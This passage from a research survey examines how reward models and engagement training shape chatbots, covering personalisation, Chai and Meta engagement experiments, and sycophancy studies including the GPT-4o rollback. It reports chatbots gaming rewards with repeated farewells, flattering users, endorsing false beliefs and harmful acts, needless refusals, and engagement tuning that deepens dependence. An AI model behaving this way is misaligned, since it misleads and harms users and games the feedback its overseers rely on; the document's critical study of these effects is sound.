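A developer that knows which group each rater belongs to can train a separate reward model for each group. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) did something similar for judgements about fairness in content moderation, training models on annotations from different demographic groups and combining their predictions by voting. This made predictions more accurate for several combinations of demographic characteristics.

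If everyone gets the same chatbot, the developer still has to decide how to combine the reward models. In the example of the two groups, group 1's reward model would score reply A higher by 0.41, and group 2's would score it lower by 2.20. Averaging the scores by group size puts A behind by 0.38, so B wins. If each reward model's preferred reply were instead counted as a vote weighted by group size, A would win by 70 to 30.

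Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which doesn't require the developer to know the groups. The reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and the range is wide if people with different hidden contexts would disagree about the reply. More data from the same people would not necessarily narrow the range, because it reflects disagreement rather than a lack of evidence.

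One test used a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. The replies' text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness half, 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness half, and 53% when it learned from both. A developer could use a drop like this to detect disagreements that nobody has recorded.

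Reward models then compared pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A standard model trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. Training only on the harmlessness half reduced this to 3.7%, but the model then recognised helpful replies no better than chance. When replies were judged by the bottom 1% of their score ranges, the best distributional model preferred the harmful reply 13.4% of the time and was almost as accurate on helpfulness as the standard model (66.2% against 68.2%).

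This cautious scoring could protect a minority from replies that most people like and the minority finds harmful, but only if the data include the minority's objections.

### Personalised reward models

Personalisation avoids having to choose one standard for everyone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does this with a few reward functions that all users share and a set of weights for each user:

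reward for user u = w₁(u) × r₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × r₂(x, y) + …

If r₁ measured brevity and r₂ warmth, a user who likes short, businesslike replies would have a high w₁ and a low w₂. The developer only has to estimate the weights for each new user, since the functions stay the same.

Predicting one person's preferences is still difficult. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on pooled PRISM ratings picked the preferred reply 64% of the time for people whose ratings it had not seen. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of individual preferences, the best reward models reached 75.9%. A language model given each user's actual criteria scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the preferences were clear enough to predict, but the reward models had failed to infer them.

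*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation with 530 participants from the original PRISM study, who returned two years later to compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was a small generic model. The second was given a description of the participant in its prompt and, for some participants, was a larger model. The third was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The fourth was trained on the same ratings but also learned a short numerical profile of each person.

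| Version | Chosen as best opening reply | Later rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal profiles | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Training on everyone's ratings produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personal profiles added only 1.5 points. Some of the improvement came from the two trained versions writing longer replies, since every extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the version with personal profiles still had a significant advantage over the generic model.

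For new users, this version uses a general profile based on the preferences of the people in its training data. A new user whose group the developer left out of that data would therefore still get replies suited to other people.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for missing users. In the same study, GPT-4o played each participant after reading that person's real conversations, but picked their favourite version only 40.1% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) asked AI judges to rate text as members of particular groups would. For models trained to follow instructions, this moved the ratings closer to those of White people and men but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women, mainly in judgements of offensiveness.

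### Preferences that a chatbot should not satisfy

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM participants' written wishes, argues that a single reward model serves some users unfairly and that developers might do better to personalise replies. But personalisation can reinforce wishes that harm the user. For example, a woman with an eating disorder may consistently prefer replies that praise her for fasting, and a reward model personalised to her would learn to favour them. If the model were trained on everyone's preferences, other users' would probably outweigh hers.

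In the data, she looks the same as the student who needs a Pell Grant. Both belong to a minority with a clear preference that most users don't share, and their comparisons don't show that getting what they want would help one and harm the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous for a similar reason, because it favours the people with the most extreme preferences.

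Experiments with user profiles suggest that personalization can make chatbots too agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that placing a matching user profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, though it notes that a chatbot can take account of how a person sees herself and still give constructive advice. Both studies put information about the user in the model's context, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models trained for each person.

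Supporters of pluralism don't generally propose to satisfy every preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset for learning more diverse preferences, does not recommend steering models to "any and all preferences" as a goal. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should first set a floor that no preference can override, even though this rules out many things people want.

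A developer could personalise length, tone and subject matter while requiring every user's replies to meet the same minimum safety score. The woman with the eating disorder could then get short, warm replies that don't praise her for fasting. But the safety score also depends on raters, and in Ali's study men and women disagreed about how toxic the same answers were.

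## What happened when deployed chatbots were trained for engagement

A company that runs a chatbot can see whether people keep talking to it and come back, without asking them to judge anything. Three papers report what happened when companies with chatbots already in public use tried to increase this behaviour, or a reaction that tends to go with it. Chai Research published the first in 2023, and Meta published the other two in 2025 and 2026. Both companies randomly assigned users to old and new versions, so there is good evidence that the new versions changed users' behaviour, but it is much less clear whether the changes were good for them.

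### Chai: choosing replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. Their chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

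The team labelled the chatbot's replies according to users' behaviour. In one scheme, every reply counted as engaging except the last one or two before the user stopped writing. In another, a reply counted as engaging unless the user asked for a new one. The team then trained a reward model to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's parameters never changed, so this was a weaker intervention than retraining it, and Chai could have undone it by switching off the reward model.

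The amount of training data mattered more than the size of the reward model. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. Conversations were 51% longer with a reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would continue. Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened them by roughly another 14%, but generating more drafts is slower and more expensive, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

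Chai followed separate groups of new users for thirty days to see which label kept people on the app. The changes are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

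The reward model that hardly lengthened conversations increased retention about twice as much as the one that lengthened them most. One explanation is that people tolerate short conversations but leave an app that keeps giving them replies they want to replace. The results from star ratings support this explanation. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get the maximum of four stars barely changed conversation length, while models that predicted whether it would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

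According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, and this led to more than 30% better retention. However, the largest increase in length reported in the body of the paper is 54%, and about 17 percentage points of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The reward model that improved retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. The retention figures are also relative, so if 5 in 100 newcomers normally stayed for a month, a 30% increase would mean 6.5 in 100.

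On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Such extremes make an average unstable, so the team excluded conversations of more than 100 messages from its measure of length. This is statistically sensible, but it means the main result leaves out the app's heaviest use.

The same conversations probably influenced the reward model heavily. The training data contained one example for every reply by the chatbot, so a conversation of 5,000 messages could supply as many examples as 500 conversations of ten messages. The paper mentions no limit on the number of examples from one conversation. It also doesn't describe how the selected replies differed from the others, so it's unclear whether the chatbot became funnier, more romantic or more likely to discourage people from leaving.

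### Meta AI: training for hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows much more clearly how the replies changed. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
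| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the larger gain in hearts and about 1% to 19% for the smaller one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent. But one person may send dozens of prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

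Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and a 16% loss for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The gap between scores is easier to interpret. If the aggressive version trailed by 0.25 on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's reply 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. These losses are modest on average, but they could be concentrated in conversations where accuracy matters.

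Safety violations rose by 13 or 14 per 1,000 test prompts. The paper gives no margin of error for this increase, and tripling the weight on hearts did not make it any larger. Even so, the introduction's claim that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is a little too favourable.

The clearest change in tone was that replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user tells the chatbot that the day is going badly. The baseline's reply offers to listen and asks what is on the user's mind. The moderate version's reply adds that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of places to get help, but doesn't end with a question. The list could be what a person in trouble needs, but someone who only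 wanted to talk might feel dismissed.

The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because users often give hearts as they leave. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Meta calls this reward hacking. It found the repeated farewells only in the aggressive version, although the moderate version also said "bye" more often.

A reward like Chai's would have discouraged these farewells, because Chai labelled a reply that ended the conversation as a failure. So training for approval and training for engagement can have opposite effects on a chatbot's behaviour. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to stay, but that was a correlation. Their A/B test could have shown whether a version that earns more hearts also keeps more users, but they report only the hearts.

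Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which also supplied many of the hearts in the training data. People may be lonely or upset more often in these conversations than when they ask for a recipe. The paper reports results by type of use, not type of user, so it can't show whether lonely or upset users responded differently from everyone else.

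### Meta's social chatbots: fifteen versions

In the longest of the three projects, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Meta's social apps. They tested the first seven mostly inside Meta, then released the other eight to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. In their last internal comparison, annotators still preferred replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly more often than replies from Meta's model.

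Each public version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old. Meta tracked engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test in which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Clicks played a small part in the training. The main reward came from annotators' judgements of how engaging the replies were, and Meta used predictions of users' behaviour only to help choose training examples. Real users' engagement mattered mainly afterwards, when Meta decided which changes to keep. For example, the company switched from one reinforcement learning method to another after a test in which the new method increased breadth by 1.5%. A developer can therefore steer a chatbot towards engagement without training it on clicks,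 by using A/B tests to select the changes that keep users active.

The table shows the results for the public versions. The win rates are the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt. Meta calculated them separately for prompts from users and from internal testing.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
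|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. In their figures, seven versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, and only four had statistically significant improvements in both.

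Some of the gains also came from pictures rather than better replies. Version 9 let users ask characters for pictures, and in a comparison with a text-only chatbot, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about the same as the version's total gain. Version 10 let characters send pictures without being asked, which was the main source of that version's improvement, according to the paper.

### Version 12

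Meta's reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, the highest win rate of any public version. Successful versions had typically won between 50% and 65%. On internal prompts, version 12 won only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to −0.2%.

Nie and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation. They thought training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and had fitted it too closely to the user conversations used to build that model. Although version 12 didn't drive people away in large numbers, it had the project's best score and its worst result for depth.

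Meta then decided to keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and to treat a large gap between the two kinds of prompt as a warning. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as 70%. It says that versions 13 to 15 met the new constraints, but version 14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, which predated the rule, had also exceeded 65% and done very well.

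A high win rate alone therefore predicted failure poorly. The gap looks more useful, since it was 27 points for version 12, 11 points for version 14 and 3 points for version 11. But with only one clear failure among eight versions, Meta can't really know which rule would have caught it or where to set the limit.

### How the characters changed

The characters became more upbeat. An AI judge rated 47% of version 1's replies as positive and 63% of version 8's. More than half of this increase came before the public launch, when few users had tried the chatbot. Annotators' preferences probably explain much of the increase, so removing users' clicks from training would not necessarily make a chatbot less effusive.

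Some of the other changes look like improvements. In tests where people mildly challenged the characters, violations of the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Over the whole project, needless refusals fell from 19.6% to 14.6% on internal prompts. They also fell on users' prompts, but the paper gives conflicting figures. Its results table shows a drop from 48.8% to 20.4%, while its discussion describes one from over 20% to under 5%. The paper doesn't report how often the characters refused harmful requests, so these figures don't show whether they also became more willing to comply with those.

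The chatbot was worse at maths than the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, version 7 scored 50.5% and the Llama model 68.0%. However, the chatbot's MATH score rose from 35.4% in version 2 to 58.7% in version 14 as training for engagement continued, partly because Meta mixed general training data into each version. Its score on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14.

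A small experiment with emojis showed that a chatbot's habit can grow even when the reward doesn't favour it. Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so the model could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues explain that a chatbot imitates the style of the conversation so far, and the training conversations already contained emojis. Meta now cleans up these conversations before training.

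### Engagement and wellbeing

The companies' argument that engagement reflects value has some merit. Nobody has to use a companion app, and Chai's new users could have left on any of the thirty days. Fewer needless refusals and characters that stay in character are improvements by almost any standard, and entertainment is a good reason to talk to a chatbot. If people return because they enjoy themselves, the number of visits is a rough measure of their enjoyment.

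All three papers measure users' behaviour but not their wellbeing or dependence on the chatbot, and none reports separate results for high-risk users. Nie and colleagues say conversations on their platform centre on entertainment, social connections and wellbeing, yet they judge success with users only by engagement.

A randomised trial from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a more engaging chatbot is better for people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Meta built its social characters. They altered its internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cooler and more formal to warmer and more personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four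 weeks.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cool ones. Averaged over the month, they found the two equally helpful, but the warm versions left them about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

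Higher ratings for engagement came with no detectable average benefit or harm to people's emotional or social health. After a month, the difference between the warm and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but small average effects in either direction.

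The trial found some signs of dependence. Across all versions, 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person followed this pattern. The estimate is fairly fragile because it rests on trends in individual ratings and a one-sided statistical test. The sessions were also short and scheduled, so the trial can't show what happens when someone chooses to talk to a chatbot for five hours a night.

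The results matter for how companies run A/B tests. If the warm versions' advantage shrank steadily from 11 points to 4, it would still have been about 9.5 points at the end of the first working week. Meta's seven-day tests would mostly have measured that early appeal. In Chai's longer test, the advantage in retention kept growing over the thirty days, so novelty can't fully explain it. But retention measures only whether people come back, and in the trial the warm versions strengthened attachment even as their appeal faded.

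Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes evidence that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students with a companion designed to promote wellness reported better wellbeing than students without it. In another study, people who texted an AI companion every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. These studies mostly compare having a companion with doing something else. Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing what a company that trains for engagement needs to know, which is whether a more engaging companion is better than a less engaging one.

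Heavier use tends to go with worse outcomes, but the direction of causation is hard to establish. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. The trial randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different topics, but they chose how much to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

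*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion app, for about a year. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep using it, and those who kept using it tended to spend less time with other people in person and have lower wellbeing. The link was tiny, as starting one standard deviation higher in intensity was associated with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they already had less company.

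The evidence on high-risk users is thinner and more mixed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the positive link between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites work that links intensive use and weak human support to lower wellbeing. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found less loneliness among people who used AI for companionship, but more among those of them who depended on it emotionally. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concludes that studies have documented harms such as dependence in some groups but have not established how large an effect chatbots have across the population.

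An average engagement figure doesn't show which group of users is responding. Suppose 950 of a chatbot's 1,000 active users each send 20 messages a week, and the other 50, who depend on it heavily, each send 400, for a total of 39,000. If the 50 heavy users send 38% more messages and nobody else changes, engagement depth rises by 19%, about as much as in Meta's best result. It would rise by the same amount if all 1,000 users sent 19% more.

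## How training on approval produces flattery and agreement

People like to hear that they are right, and some will give a chatbot higher ratings for agreeing with them even when they are wrong. A model trained on these ratings can learn to agree with users regardless of the facts. Even a weak preference for agreement among raters can have this effect, because training amplifies it.

### How a slight preference grows

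Suppose that users state a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. When raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model therefore scores the agreeing reply higher by log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. The table shows how often the trained model would agree, and how often it would agree if raters instead chose the correcting reply 55% of the time.

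| β | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. If p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the false belief, training changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

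Here m₁ is the average of exp(r ÷ β) over the agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over the correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if it is smaller. The change is tiny when p is close to 0, so this training is fairly unlikely to make a very rare mistake common. If the starting model agreed with the false belief in 1 reply in 1,000, the same raters and a β of 0.2 would raise that to fewer than 3 in 1,000. The risk is greatest on questions where the starting model sometimes agrees with the false belief and sometimes corrects it.

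Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. The effect of light training depends on the log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one, averaged over all comparisons between the two. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing reply endorses something absurd. The log-odds are 0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth, so the average is −0.11 and training reduces agreement. Heavy training can still increase agreement if a few agreeing replies have very high scores, because those replies then largely determine m₁.

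### Evidence that raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. When users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet, the assistants analysed the poems without correcting the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked.

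These models are now old, but newer ones still behave this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a plain statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

The poetry test suggests that ignorance doesn't cause sycophancy, and research on models' internal workings supports this. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, carries the user's stated opinion to the point where the model retrieves its answer. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

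To find out whether human judgements contribute, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a regression to predict which reply the rater had chosen. A single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example above is realistic for such a bias. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, so when the user was wrong, the ratings favoured both agreement and accuracy.

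The team next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the persuasive replies, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts and the correction came without an explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the persuasive replies, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who were judging somebody else's mistake and could not look anything up, also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

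Optimising for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and the model repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the users' mistakes and gave in less to their suggested answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

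A recent paper from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, casts doubt on the idea that human ratings are the main source of flattery and agreement. In the study, a language model graded how validating the replies in three preference datasets were and whether the user's claim deserved validation.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
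| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more validating reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strongest where the user had made a valid claim. In the harmful cases, where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more validating reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

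The data support the paper's conclusion that people don't generally prefer flattery. They are less reassuring about what happens after training, since a 59% preference is larger than the 55% in the example. The paper warns that a reward model trained on many valid claims, where preferring agreement is sound, may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models make this error. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong opinion, and generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a reward model pick the best of several replies, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Optimising for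 these scores would therefore make a chatbot more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT's default model made it flatter people so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained the cause briefly and confidently in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), then wrote at greater length and more cautiously in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

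The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI added this reward to others for qualities such as correctness and safety. The combined model did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the model because users had responded well.

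The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

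OpenAI was sure of what it had changed and what its tests had shown, but much less sure of why the model had become sycophantic:

| Claim in OpenAI's second account | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As a fact |
| Offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good | As a fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
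| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift | As likely |
| Each of the changes may have played a part | As an early assessment |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

In its first account, OpenAI had more bluntly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Establishing the role of the ratings would have required training the same update without them and comparing the two models, and neither account describes such a test. The thumbs reward is therefore a plausible but unproven cause, though it fits the theory well.

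*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the released version, known internally as HH, had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem, unless the discussion never became part of the formal review.

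GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an expert's impression. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes try models on volunteers first, and publish each update's known limitations. These changes address the main weakness of the old process. Training and the A/B test both relied on users' approval, so a model could pass the test by flattering users.

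The promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing. Users returned more often to the sycophantic version, so a measure based on return visits might have favoured it too.

### Why people reward advice that misleads them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied a broader kind of sycophancy than agreement with false claims. They counted how often a chatbot endorses what the user has done or plans to do. For example, if a user admits she may have treated a friend badly and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her words but still takes her side.

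Researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three kinds of message. The first was 3,027 requests for advice, where human advisers had endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. On average, the models endorsed the action 48% more than the humans did. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the person had behaved badly, and the models endorsed the person's action in an average of 51% of cases. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act in an average of 47% of cases.

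The paper's summary figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a difference in percentage points, and it assumes that humans would never have endorsed the actions in the last two sets. For the Reddit posts this is true by construction, although the result also held when crowdworkers supplied the comparison. The rates for the advice and the harmful acts cover only replies that clearly took a side, typically about 900 of the 3,027 for advice and 1,400 of the 6,560 for harmful acts. The models therefore endorsed harmful acts in 47% of the replies that took a side, but in a much smaller share of all replies.

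The experiments with people matter more for training because they show what users think of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. All participants rated themselves and the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the effect of getting the sycophantic adviser.

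| | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

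Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more, and often called it "objective" or "honest". When they wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

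Neither a friendly tone nor the claim that a human had written the reply significantly changed how participants judged themselves. They trusted replies labelled as AI-written less, but those replies influenced them just as much.

The study had no neutral adviser, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from the critical adviser making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not what people later did. The link to feedback buttons is also indirect, since each participant saw one adviser and rated it on a scale. Still, a reply that scores half a point higher is presumably more likely to get a thumbs-up, and a developer who sees only the thumbs-up doesn't learn that the user has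 decided not to apologise.

### Why a representative sample would not remove the bias

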